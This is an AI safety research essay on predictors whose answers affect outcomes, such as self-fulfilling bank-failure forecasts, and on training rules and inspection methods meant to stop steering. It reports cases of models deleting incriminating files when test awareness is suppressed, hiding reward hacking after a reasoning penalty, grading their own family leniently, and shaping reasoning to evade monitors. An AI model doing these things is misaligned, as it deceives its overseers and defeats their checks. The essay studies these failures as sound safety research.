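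An LCDT agent can also manipulate the results of people's choices without influencing the choices themselves. The commenter's example was an agent that swaps the wiring of two buttons, so that pressing A does what pressing B used to do. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, since it treats an observer's reaction as independent of its actions.

The false assumption causes problems even in simulating people, the main use that Shimi and Hubinger suggest. An accurate simulation of a person may contain parts that count as agents. The LCDT agent would then believe that it couldn't affect anything those parts produce, so it would misjudge every adjustment it made to its own simulation. Hubinger called this a real concern. The agent could avoid the problem by simulating people without creating agents inside itself, which might also be safer, but Hubinger wasn't sure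 it could do this efficiently.

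## Can training withhold all reward for effects while the model still predicts them?

The model may know that people read its answers and may predict what they will do, but training never rewards an answer for what it led to. This avoids the drawbacks of a counterfactual oracle, which answers a question about a world in which nobody reads the answer, and of an LCDT agent, which relies on an assumption that is usually false. Developers have to find and remove every training signal that rewards effects, and then hope that the model behaves well once its answers do have effects.

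### Guessing what has already happened

The simplest way to withhold reward for effects is to train only on outcomes that were fixed before the model guessed. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* calls this "postdiction". OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 by having it guess the hidden next word of a text. Somebody had probably written that word years earlier, so no guess could change it. Byrnes contrasts this with a train passenger who predicts at 8:00 that the train will be early, arrives late at 9:15, and asks what they should have concluded at 8:00. Learning from the outcome in this way can reward the passenger for making a prediction come true, if they have any influence over the train.

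A model trained on postdiction can still predict, because to guess the next piece of data well it has to learn patterns that span minutes or years, and these patterns also apply to the future. Byrnes suggests that postdiction may even be safer than the erasure rule, because nobody has to stop an answer from leaking before the outcome is known.

Developers can train a language model to forecast in the same way. They collect questions that events have already settled, such as whether a certain bank failed in a past year, and show the model only text from before the answer was known. If that text contains hints of the outcome, the model learns to look for hints instead of forecasting. Developers also have to leave out questions where people acted on an earlier version's forecasts, because those forecasts may have influenced the outcome, even if it was settled before the new model's training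 began. If the earlier forecasts started bank runs, for example, the training data would include the resulting failures, and the new model would learn to forecast more of them.

Whether training rewards a model for its effects also depends on how the training corrects the network. Standard training uses the program's own equations to calculate how the error would change if each number in the network changed slightly. This calculation includes only the operations that the developers intended. If the network happened to corrupt the stored answers by flipping bits in memory, standard training would not reinforce that behavior. Training by trial and error would, because it keeps whatever lowers the measured error. Byrnes considers the standard method an improvement in this respect, but not a complete protection.

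### Blocking one path from the answer to the score

Postdiction doesn't help developers who want a system to learn from what happens after they release it. They can instead let its outputs affect the world but exclude some of those effects from its score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, analyse this with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. For a system that recommends news articles, a simple diagram has two paths:

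- recommendation → clicks
- recommendation → the user's preferences → clicks

The system can have an incentive to control the user's preferences only if a path runs from its action, through those preferences, to its reward, as the lower path does here. Farquhar and colleagues remove that path from the objective, though it still exists in the world. They score each possible recommendation by the clicks it would get if the user had the preferences that would have followed some default recommendation. An article that suits the user's existing tastes gets full credit, with no added reward for changing those tastes.

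Developers can do the same for the bank by removing the effect of the announcement on depositors. The best answer then depends on which default they choose. If the default is to announce nothing, the probability of failure is 0.2, so the best answer is 0.2, as for a counterfactual oracle. If the default is to announce 0.6, the probability of failure is 0.98, so the best answer is 0.98.

Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Few people would want engineers to write down which beliefs users should hold, so it seems better to give the system no incentive to influence them. Rewarding it for keeping beliefs as they are would not achieve this, because it would then have a reason to interfere with anyone about to change their mind.

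A model with no incentive to change people's beliefs may still change them as a side effect. The method is therefore safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Depositors close to panic are not stable, because an oracle that honestly announces 0.6 will ruin the bank even if it has no incentive to do so. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem. Experiments also generally can't measure the effect along a single path over more than one time step, so developers have to calculate it from a causal model and depend on that causal model being right.

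A stop-gradient serves a similar purpose with fewer resources. It makes the training program treat some quantity as a constant when calculating how to correct the model. In the mild reaction from earlier, announcing p makes the true probability g(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p. The expected squared error is p² − 2p·g(p) + g(p), which simplifies to 0.15 + 0.2p. This error rises with p, so training on the whole formula pushes the forecast down to 0, even though g(0) = 0.15. With a stop-gradient on g(p), the program leaves p's influence on g(p) out of the calculation. The slope it calculates is 2p − 2g(p), which is zero only when p = g(p), at the correct forecast of 0.3.

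In the bank example, training with a stop-gradient leads to a forecast of 0.1 if the starting forecast is below 0.5, and 0.98 if it is 0.5 or above. The stop-gradient removes the reward for a false answer, but which true answer the model reaches still depends on where it starts.

### How an outer loop puts the reward back

Developers can withhold a reward when they correct a model during training, then unknowingly restore it when they choose between models. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with the two-number learner described earlier and with a second test, in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. By cooperating, it loses half a point in the current round and gains a full point in the next. The researchers rewarded it only for the current round, so it should always have defected, and under plain training it almost always did. After they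 added an outer loop that copied the more successful learners, it often cooperated. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

Another learner failed the test without any outer loop. It used Q-learning, which here means keeping a running estimate of the reward that follows each move, and it looked no further ahead than the present round. In three of five runs it still cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, most of its cooperative moves followed another cooperative move and scored 0, while most of its defections followed a defection and scored −0.5. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting, although defecting would have scored more in any given round. The learner was misled by data that its own behaviour had shaped, even though nobody had rewarded it for its influence on the future. This can't happen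 with a fixed dataset that the learner had no part in producing.

The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing someone an article increased their interest in its topic, and people came back more often if they liked what they were shown, so some change in the audience was built in. With an outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but the audience also changed faster and people's interests moved further from where they started. The outer loop caused this extra change only when recommenders were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it caused less change than plain training, so a test on weak models would have missed the problem.

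As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner changed its surroundings, another received the benefit. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to normal, with some exceptions in small populations. The rotation didn't work well in the simulated news service.

### The Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal for a predictor that gets no reward for the effects of its predictions is the Scientist AI, a design from the non-profit LawZero. To illustrate the problem, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict how the team will do. The player can be sure of being right by predicting a defeat and throwing the game. LawZero wants a predictor that could foresee this option but would have no reason to take it.

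Bengio and colleagues first use software to sort every training record into one of two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems count as facts. Everything else is recorded as something somebody said, with its source and date. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" enters the data only as a statement in the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions. The predictor has to explain why someone would say this and estimate, among other unknowns, whether the claim is true. The sorting is meant to stop the predictor from imitating people and so acquiring their goals. For the same reason, training starts from a random network instead of an existing language model.

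The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement after updating a broad set of prior beliefs on the whole dataset, which stays fixed throughout training. Developers may correct the predictor only for its distance from this target. They may not reward, rank or select any version for the actual or expected effects of its answers. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explains why the rule covers expected effects. A predictor trained to reduce its future errors could bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power, even if it never interacted with anyone during training.

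The design treats released answers as interventions. For many values of q, the predictor estimates the probability that the bank would fail if the released answer were q, written do(answer = q), rather than the probability given whatever it is about to say. It treats q as set from outside. If it instead learned that a well-informed oracle had announced 0.98, it could take this as evidence that the bank was already weak. Under do(answer = 0.98), the design lets it change its predictions about what will happen next but not its estimates of the bank's past. The correct responses are 0.1 for every q below 0.5 and 0.98 for every other q. Each question has only one correct answer, so the predictor cannot choose among several. If training or later reasoning uses these predicted effects, the design allows no correction to flow back through the released answer.

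The dataset can't contain depositors' reactions to an unreleased predictor. Bengio and colleagues assume that the future has the same causal mechanisms as the past, so the predictor could learn about depositors from their reactions to newspapers or credit ratings. They also suggest adding small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome. But the design depends on accurate answers to these counterfactual questions, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this accuracy remains an open problem.

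The scaffold, which is ordinary code, decides what to release. It picks among self-consistent answers using human-readable rules and checks each candidate for harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that releasing the 55% estimate would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

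The formal version of this check compares the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), with and without the release. If the harm is bank failure, its probability without an announcement is 0.2, which gives log-odds of about −1.4. Announcing 0.98 raises the log-odds to about 3.9, an increase of 5.3, while announcing 0.1 lowers them. Any threshold below 5.3 would block the announcement that starts the bank run.

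If people later observe what an answer caused, developers may add those observations to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it. This resembles the retraining that produced drift, but the new data can include the old predictor's announcement, so the new predictor can learn that the announcement caused the run. Byrnes proposed the same remedy for the model whose share-price guesses people secretly watched. Developers would break the rule if they then kept whichever predictor had performed best while in use, because that would recreate Krueger and colleagues' outer loop.

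### A mathematical test of neutrality

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally. The predictor's prior beliefs assign a probability to every possible history of the world. A "consequence shuffle" rearranges these histories without altering their past or the prior probability of any event. For example, it might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers, meaning that Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every shuffle σ, where Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y if x is true.

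The Bayesian posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior and the past data, which the shuffles preserve. A predictor that always answers 0.5 also has it, so the definition tests for neutrality, not accuracy. A half-trained predictor will probably fail the test because its errors are lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike.

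They illustrate the definition with a random walk. A marker on a line of whole numbers moves one step left or right each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the released forecast that it will move right, but always stays between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent. A predictor could bring the marker to 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is left of 10 and 1/4 whenever it is right of 10. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

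Now reflect the line about 0, so that left and right change places, and flip the random numbers and released forecasts to match. If all released forecasts were equally likely beforehand, this reflection is a permitted shuffle. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where z is the marker's position. Let b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 be the predictor's push to the right. The equation becomes b(−z) = −b(z), which also means that b(0) = 0. Steering to +10 needs a push of +1/4 at −5, at 0 and at 5. But a push of +1/4 at −5 requires a push of −1/4 at 5, and no push is allowed at 0. A consequence-invariant predictor can't carry out the plan.

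Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the reflection doesn't protect a target that it leaves in place. They note that a predictor that always pushes the marker back towards 0 satisfies the equation, and the same equation also allows one that always pushes it away from 0. If the marker instead moves around a circle from a random starting point, shuffles can turn any position into any other, so the predictor can't steer the marker towards any particular one. Second, protection grows with the number of shuffles that turn an outcome into a distinct alternative that queries can describe. Bengio and colleagues don't work out how many such shuffles a realistic case would have.

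The bank has no obvious mirror image. Suppose announcements of 0.1 and 0.98 are equally likely beforehand. Swapping the two announcements, and swapping failure with survival, would exchange failure after the low forecast (probability 0.1) with survival after the high one (probability 0.02). Those probabilities differ, so the swap isn't a permitted shuffle. More complicated shuffles might exist, but the definition offers this bank little direct protection, so it would have to rely on the informal rule about training signals and on the scaffold.

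### The safety bound

Even if no signal rewards steering, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if it would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a chosen limit, even with the scaffold checking its answers. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how badly they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training,

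probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this with the board game Go, where random play would win with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰ if one move in a hundred were good enough and a game needed a hundred such moves. Bengio and colleagues also imagine a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 replies for the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each error had a 1% chance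 and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They call this figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a trained network's errors are rarely independent. One false belief, for example that isolating a user from friends is harmless, could cause thousands of wrong approvals.

C should be small because training does not select for dangerous predictors. It could favour them only if danger happened to correlate with something it does select for, such as a good fit to the data.

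Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model may be the simplest one that performs well is a reason to doubt that R is small. If he is right, deceptive networks could be common among those with good scores even if training doesn't favour them. Bengio and colleagues start by counting patterns of answers, very few of which are coordinated towards a particular harm. But a short program can coordinate any number of answers, and random networks don't produce all patterns equally often. They correct for this in an appendix, where they concede that the rarity could "collapse" if harmful errors lie in directions that many networks share. They don't measure how large the correction is.

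The argument also assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind the scaffold, which could be false if many individually acceptable answers add up to harm. It assumes, too, that nobody has rigged the prior or the data. It covers only harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it leaves out, for example, a bank run started by one announcement. It also doesn't cover misuse, or several predictors that react to one another.

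Finding many dangerous predictors with similar scores would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. A weaker result holds without the claim about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior is. But any real predictor will still be some way from the posterior, and this result gives no assurance about such a predictor.

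### Good behaviour in training can continue in several ways

If developers remove every case in which an answer affected its own outcome, the training data can't show the model what to do in such cases. Rubi and Johannes point out that many policies would then score equally well in training. The policies below all give the same probability for an event that the answer can't influence, but different answers about the bank.

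| What the trained model does | Its forecast for the bank |
| --- | --- |
| Answers as if nobody will read the answer | 0.2 |
| Reports a figure that it expects to be true once announced | 0.1 or 0.98 |
| Gives the figure with the lowest expected squared error | 0.98 |
| Answers so that its later questions will be easier | Whichever figure leads to easier questions |

Rubi and Johannes describe another policy, under which a model would try to look accurate in hindsight by using any later opportunity to make its earlier forecast come true. Historical data give the model no such opportunities, so training can't distinguish it from an honest forecaster.

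Rubi and Johannes do see some reason for optimism. A model that maximizes its score has to estimate the probabilities and then work out what to report, while an honest model only has to estimate them. When answers have no effects, the second step doesn't improve the score under a proper scoring rule, so training may settle on the simpler, honest policy. An honest model could still face a choice between 0.1 and 0.98, but it wouldn't prefer 0.98 for its lower error. Hubinger's argument also relies on simplicity but reaches the opposite conclusion, and neither argument is strong evidence until someone measures which policies real training finds. Rubi and Johannes think an oracle blind to all its effects is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make it more likely.

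The Scientist AI reduces this problem by including questions about the effects of answers in training. The predictor learns to predict what would happen after each possible announcement, and the scaffold chooses among them. It is uncertain whether these predictions are right, because most of them will never have an outcome to check against.

### A model that discovers its influence unaided

A capable model could work out from a history of bank panics that giving some answers can make them true, so careful training can't hide that possibility from it.

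LawZero accepts this, since its design relies on the missing reward and not on the model being ignorant of its effects. In the discussion of *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes explains why a missing reward should matter. Training builds up a behaviour when doing a little of it improves the score and doing more improves it further. On fixed data, a slight tendency to act on the outside world doesn't improve the score, so training doesn't build it up. Hubinger's objection from simplicity still applies, because it doesn't depend on any reward for deception.

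Bengio and colleagues reply that even an accidental goal would have to show up in many coordinated errors, so the dispute again depends on the size of R. They add that the predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes long plans harder. But a goal stored in the network would be present at every query even without memory.

### Steering by mistake

A predictor might also steer because it reasons badly. In Byrnes's example, a system lowers its probability of a gloomy forecast because that forecast would cause something the system thinks is unlikely.

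The bank example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the model assigns equal probabilities to its forecast being low or high, and a 0.2 probability to the bank failing. It then learns that a low forecast leads to failure with probability 0.1 and a high one with probability 0.98. It should raise its probability of failure to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.54. If it keeps 0.2 instead, it can make its probabilities consistent only by cutting the probability of a high forecast from 50% to about 11%. This mistake moves the actual chance of failure towards the model's original estimate. Here it makes failure less likely, but a model that began with a 0.9 probability of failure would raise the probability of a high forecast to about 91% and would probably start a run.

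The same step is often good reasoning. If a theory implies that a bank should have collapsed last week and the bank is still open, the theory is less likely. The step goes wrong when the model is uncertain about its own answer, because that answer then determines what happens. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* gives a human example, in which someone dismisses a rapid takeoff in AI because its consequences would be bizarre. Byrnes adds that even this isn't always a mistake, so a developer can't simply forbid this kind of reasoning.

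When the Scientist AI's predictor treats its answer as set from outside, the answer's consequences can't count as evidence about what the answer will be. Bengio and colleagues also suggest splitting the AI's training objective into two parts, one for its explanations of past data and one for its forecasts. A stop-gradient between them prevents the model from improving its forecasts by changing what it believes about the past. Bengio and colleagues haven't shown that this split satisfies their formal definition.

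Both measures govern how developers train and query the network. A trained network may still use rough shortcuts internally, and one of these could contain the mistake. Byrnes expects further training to correct it, which seems plausible when the system eventually gets feedback that it was wrong. A steering error is harder to detect because the forecast may come true.

### Which current training methods break the rule

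Much of the training used for today's AI assistants breaks the rule. LawZero argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to care about the consequences of its outputs. Fornasiere and colleagues also exclude standard reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions. The table applies the rule to common kinds of training.

| Training method | What determines the reward or correction | Does it follow the rule? |
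| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting existing text | Words that somebody has already written | Yes |
| Forecasting events that are already settled | The recorded outcome | Yes, if nobody acted on the model's forecasts |
| Solving problems with a fixed answer key | Whether the answer matches the key | Yes, if the model can't affect the grading |
| Learning from human ratings | How the answer affects the rater | No |
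| Completing tasks on a computer | The state of the computer afterwards | No |
| Scoring forecasts after publication | An event that the forecast may have changed | No |
| Keeping the version that users like best | How users respond to each version | No |

Training against an answer key is a borderline case. A model can earn its reward for adding numbers correctly without changing anything, so this training resembles postdiction. But a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests can earn the same reward by editing the tests, if it has access to them.

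Training a model to predict existing text does not reward it for its effects, but the model can still pick up goals from the writing it imitates. If developers make a forecaster by retraining an ordinary assistant on settled questions, the forecaster may therefore keep habits from both the imitation and the ratings used to train the assistant. Bengio and colleagues suggest a different experiment, retraining an existing language model with the Scientist AI's own objective and sorted data. They think this could provide evidence of their method's advantages.

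## Can inspection of a model's internals or written reasoning enforce the restriction?

Developers who follow the ban on reward know how they trained a model, but not which of several equally successful policies it learned. They could try to find out by inspecting the network's internals or by reading the reasoning the model writes before it replies. An inspector would have to look for something different to enforce each of the bans on self-knowledge, inference and use.

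### What the inspector has to find

As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to detect a particular piece of information. To check the ban on self-knowledge, researchers could record a model's activations while it reads its own forecasts and those of other authors, then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. A successful probe might detect only writing style, so the researchers would also need forecasts by another author in the same style. If the probe fails, the activations may still contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

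To enforce the ban on inference, an inspector needs evidence that the model is computing the effects of an answer it might give. One sign would be an internal estimate of the chance of a bank run that rises when the candidate answer changes from 0.1 to 0.98. Evidence that the model represents a bank run isn't enough. Nor is evidence that it represents the general rule that depositors panic when a trusted AI predicts a failure, because it needs that rule to answer the economist's harmless question about AI forecasts and share prices.

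For the ban on use, the inspector has to find out whether the estimate influences the answer, and a probe can't settle that.

### Why a probe can't detect use

Suppose a probe reads a model's internal estimate of the chance of a bank run, and the model gives the bank a high probability of failure whenever that estimate is high. The estimate may have caused the answer. The model may instead have computed its answer first and then predicted what depositors would do, or bad news about the bank's loans may have raised both figures. The probe could be equally accurate in all three cases.

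Researchers can separate them by running the model on the same question, overwriting the estimate partway through and letting the computation continue. If the answer changes and they have changed nothing else, the estimate influences the answer. This intervention follows the same logic as do(answer = p), but it sets a quantity inside the network instead of the answer.

Interventions can miss a model's use of the estimate or falsely suggest it. The network may hold a second copy of the estimate, so the answer stays the same even though the model uses the information. Overwriting activations can also change the answer by disrupting the network generally or by altering another concept encoded in the same activations.

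### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Anthropic has intervened on a related kind of self-knowledge, a model's awareness that it is being tested. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), researchers first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, few of which are active at once. They used it to compare the finished model with a copy saved earlier in training. On tests of misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activation had increased most.

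On questions about the model's opinions, the feature that fell most was one for AI self-reflection. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to give reflective answers about itself. But on a set of 100 honeypots, the finished model said more than 80% of the time that it seemed to be in a test. An inspector who saw only the drop in the feature might have concluded that the model was losing its self-knowledge.

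The researchers then chose fourteen directions in the network's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were features from the autoencoder, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting statements. For example, they took the activations for a statement that the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation and subtracted those for a statement that it was talking with a user. While the model worked through the honeypots, they pushed its activations against one of these directions at a time.

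Without any intervention, the model took no misaligned actions. Suppressing any of the fourteen directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them also led to misaligned actions, in at most 8–9% of honeypots. The model took no misaligned actions when the researchers pushed along ten random features as a control.

In one scenario, a company was about to run a scan that could expose the model's misconduct, and the model could delete the incriminating files first. It normally refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction in its activations that represents being tested, it deleted the files. Unstated awareness of a test may therefore have influenced the original refusal.

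The random controls make it unlikely that just any strong push would have had the same effect. But the researchers tuned the pushes' strength to produce visible effects, and 8–9% is the largest of fourteen results, so that figure is probably higher than the typical effect. The model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which Anthropic found unusual, so the push may have degraded its reasoning. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour.

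The effect also varied between tests. On 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, suppression raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, but on a test about financial crimes the rate stayed at zero.

Anthropic also checked whether four of the features could predict behaviour without any intervention. Researchers collected ten responses to each honeypot from the earlier copy of the model. Among responses that never mentioned a test, the features predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance. Activations recorded during a response may just reflect what the model has already written, so the researchers also tried using only activations from the prompt, and the predictions were even weaker. An inspector who relied on these predictions alone might have dismissed the features. The weak predictions are compatible with the intervention results,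 because an intervention can move a feature much further than it normally varies.

A model can also represent something clearly without this having much effect on its behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that tests and real use were largely distinguishable in the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, but that awareness of tests had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

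### Putting activations into words

A probe detects only what researchers have trained it to detect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses a more open-ended tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in words. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become heavily dependent on it. The model behaved well and nobody mentioned grading, but the tool's descriptions of its activations included "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts, the model acted as if a hidden grader were checking its work.

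A grader is a kind of reader, so these findings are more relevant to the restriction than findings about test awareness. A model that represents a grader has at least part of what it needs to choose answers for their effect on the grader. However, the researchers mostly examined transcripts that their monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the findings don't show how common this is. All the activations came from an early copy of the model, and the descriptions come from a trained system and could be wrong.

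Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema describes the method, this link is a judge's interpretation of the readings. Without an intervention, nobody knows whether the model would have chosen differently if it had not suspected a test.

Researchers could adapt Anthropic's interventions to test whether a model considers the effects of its answers. They could build a direction from the statements "depositors will read this forecast" and "nobody will read this forecast", then suppress it while the model answers the bank question. If the answer changed, they would know that the model takes its readers into account, but not whether the model was steering them.

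### Asking with readers and without

An inspector can make a similar comparison without access to the model's internals. She asks the model twice for the probability that the bank will fail, saying once that a newspaper will publish the answer and once that a program will store it unread until the outcome is known.

Anthropic used this kind of paired test to look for favouritism in Mythos 5.1. The model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour after being told that they came from either another copy of Claude or a different company's model. It scored the same transcript 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that it came from Claude. This difference is a bias, because only the stated author changed.

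The bank test is harder to interpret because publication changes the correct answer from 0.2 to either 0.1 or 0.98. We would expect a change from 0.2 to 0.98 both from an oracle optimizing for the bank to fail and from one optimizing only for accuracy. An oracle that answers 0.2 both times satisfies the strict ban on use but misinforms the depositors. Cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for a model behaving the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. That is a sensible goal for a model's conduct, but a forecaster that gave the same answer whether or not anyone would read it would be inaccurate on questions where its answer affects the outcome.

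To separate accurate prediction from steering, the inspector can keep the readers and change the question in two ways.

- She can make the panic milder, so that the true probability of failure after a high announcement is 0.7 instead of 0.98. The self-consistent answers are then 0.1 and 0.7, with expected squared errors of 0.09 and 0.21. The high forecast no longer has the lower error.
- She can ask how likely the bank is to survive. Depositors stay calm if the announced probability of survival is above 0.5 and otherwise rush to withdraw their money, so the self-consistent answers are 0.9 and 0.02.

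| Oracle | Nobody reads the answer | Depositors read it | They read it, with a milder panic | They read an answer about survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores its readers | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Always gives the higher self-consistent figure | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Seeks the lowest expected squared error | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Wants the bank to fail and gives self-consistent answers | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

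The basic test, run with and without readers, gives the same result for the last three oracles. If the panic is milder, the oracle that minimizes error switches to 0.1 and the bank probably survives. Asking about survival distinguishes the other two, because the oracle that always gives the higher figure then keeps depositors calm, while the one that aims to make the bank fail still starts a run.

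If a question has only one self-consistent answer, the inspector can compare the forecast with that answer. In the mild-reaction example, an honest published forecast is 0.3 and the best-scoring one is 0. An oracle could also announce 0 by mistake, so the inspector would need to check many questions for errors that consistently improve the score or favour one kind of outcome.

These comparisons require the inspector to know roughly how readers react, or to invent a case and state the reactions in the question. She also has to guess what the oracle might be steering towards. An oracle that cared only about how many paper records people keep might choose among bank forecasts by a harmless rule and pass every test in the table. (The formal symmetry that Bengio and colleagues propose is hard to test from outside for a related reason, since the inspector would have to know which histories of the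 world the model considers equally likely.)

The comparison also depends on the model believing what the inspector tells it about its readers. If it concludes that both versions are tests, it may expect no readers and answer 0.2 both times. It would look like an oracle that ignores its readers, even if it accounts for them when a newspaper publishes its forecasts. The inspector could repeat the questions while suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, but she would have to show that the suppression had not changed the answers in some other way.

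### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an inspector can read it without special tools. If a model writes "if I announce 0.98, depositors will panic", it has almost certainly broken the ban on inference. To test whether the sentence influences the answer, the inspector can replace it with "depositors ignore these forecasts" and let the model continue. This test intervenes on the text instead of the activations. A change in the answer wouldn't prove steering, since an honest forecaster also needs to know how depositors react.

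Reasoning that never mentions readers is much weaker evidence. In some of the Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the model wrote at length about whether to take a harmful action, but readings of its activations suggested that it had already decided to. If an oracle had already settled on 0.98, editing the reasoning that followed might not change its answer, even if it had chosen 0.98 because of the effect on depositors.

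Models also have some control over what they write in their reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at it than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

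### What happened when Google penalized reasoning by accident

Developers might want to penalize a model whenever its reasoning mentions the effects of its answer. An accident at Google suggests how this could go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

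Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used words associated with hacking 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the model would have taken about 11 without mentioning them at the start and about 46 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. An inspector who tracked the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse.

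In a comparable run, Google hid the model's thoughts, and talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in such talk, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking. The affected run was also small and not part of any production model. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

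### Would penalizing talk of effects do the same?

Suppose developers score an oracle's bank forecasts after publication and also penalize any mention of depositors in its reasoning. The oracle can avoid the penalty by no longer taking depositors into account, but then it announces 0.2, with an expected squared error of 0.10. If it takes them into account without writing about them, it also avoids the penalty and can still announce 0.98, with an expected squared error of about 0.02. Training therefore favours hiding the reasoning about depositors over stopping it, which removes the text that would have warned the developers.

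The parallel is weaker if training doesn't reward the oracle for the effects of its answers. If the oracle is trained on questions that were settled long ago and that its readers couldn't influence, thinking about those readers doesn't improve its score. A penalty could then remove the thought itself, since dropping it wouldn't lower the score. But a model trained this way would also have little reason to write about its readers, so developers would have few examples to penalize.

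A penalty on the written reasoning might stop the oracle from predicting depositors' reactions if the prediction takes a long chain of steps that the network can't carry out without writing them down. That protection would shrink as models became able to do more of the reasoning internally. The bank example has only one threshold and two outcomes, so it would probably be among the first cases where the penalty stopped working.

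In another respect, penalizing talk of effects is worse than what happened at Google. Google wanted none of the shortcuts, but an honest oracle may have to consider depositors to find that 0.2 would be wrong once published. A penalty for mentioning depositors would apply both to this oracle and to one trying to cause a bank run. If both learned to leave depositors out of their reasoning, an inspector could no longer use that reasoning to tell them apart.

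Developers can avoid this by reading the reasoning but never using it in training. They can easily break that rule by accident if they discard each model whose reasoning mentions its influence and retrain until they get one whose reasoning doesn't. This process is an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues tested. It selects for reasoning that doesn't mention influence, so a model that steers without writing about it passes as easily as one that doesn't steer.

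## What does the restriction cost on questions about the future?

The restriction doesn't reduce accuracy when an answer can't influence what it describes. On other questions, the effect on accuracy depends on which version developers adopt. Under the ban on reward, an oracle may still predict how readers will react, so its answers need not be less accurate. Under the bans on self-knowledge and inference, and under the strict ban on use, it will usually give the counterfactual answer, which may be wrong once people have read it.

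### Which questions the answer can change

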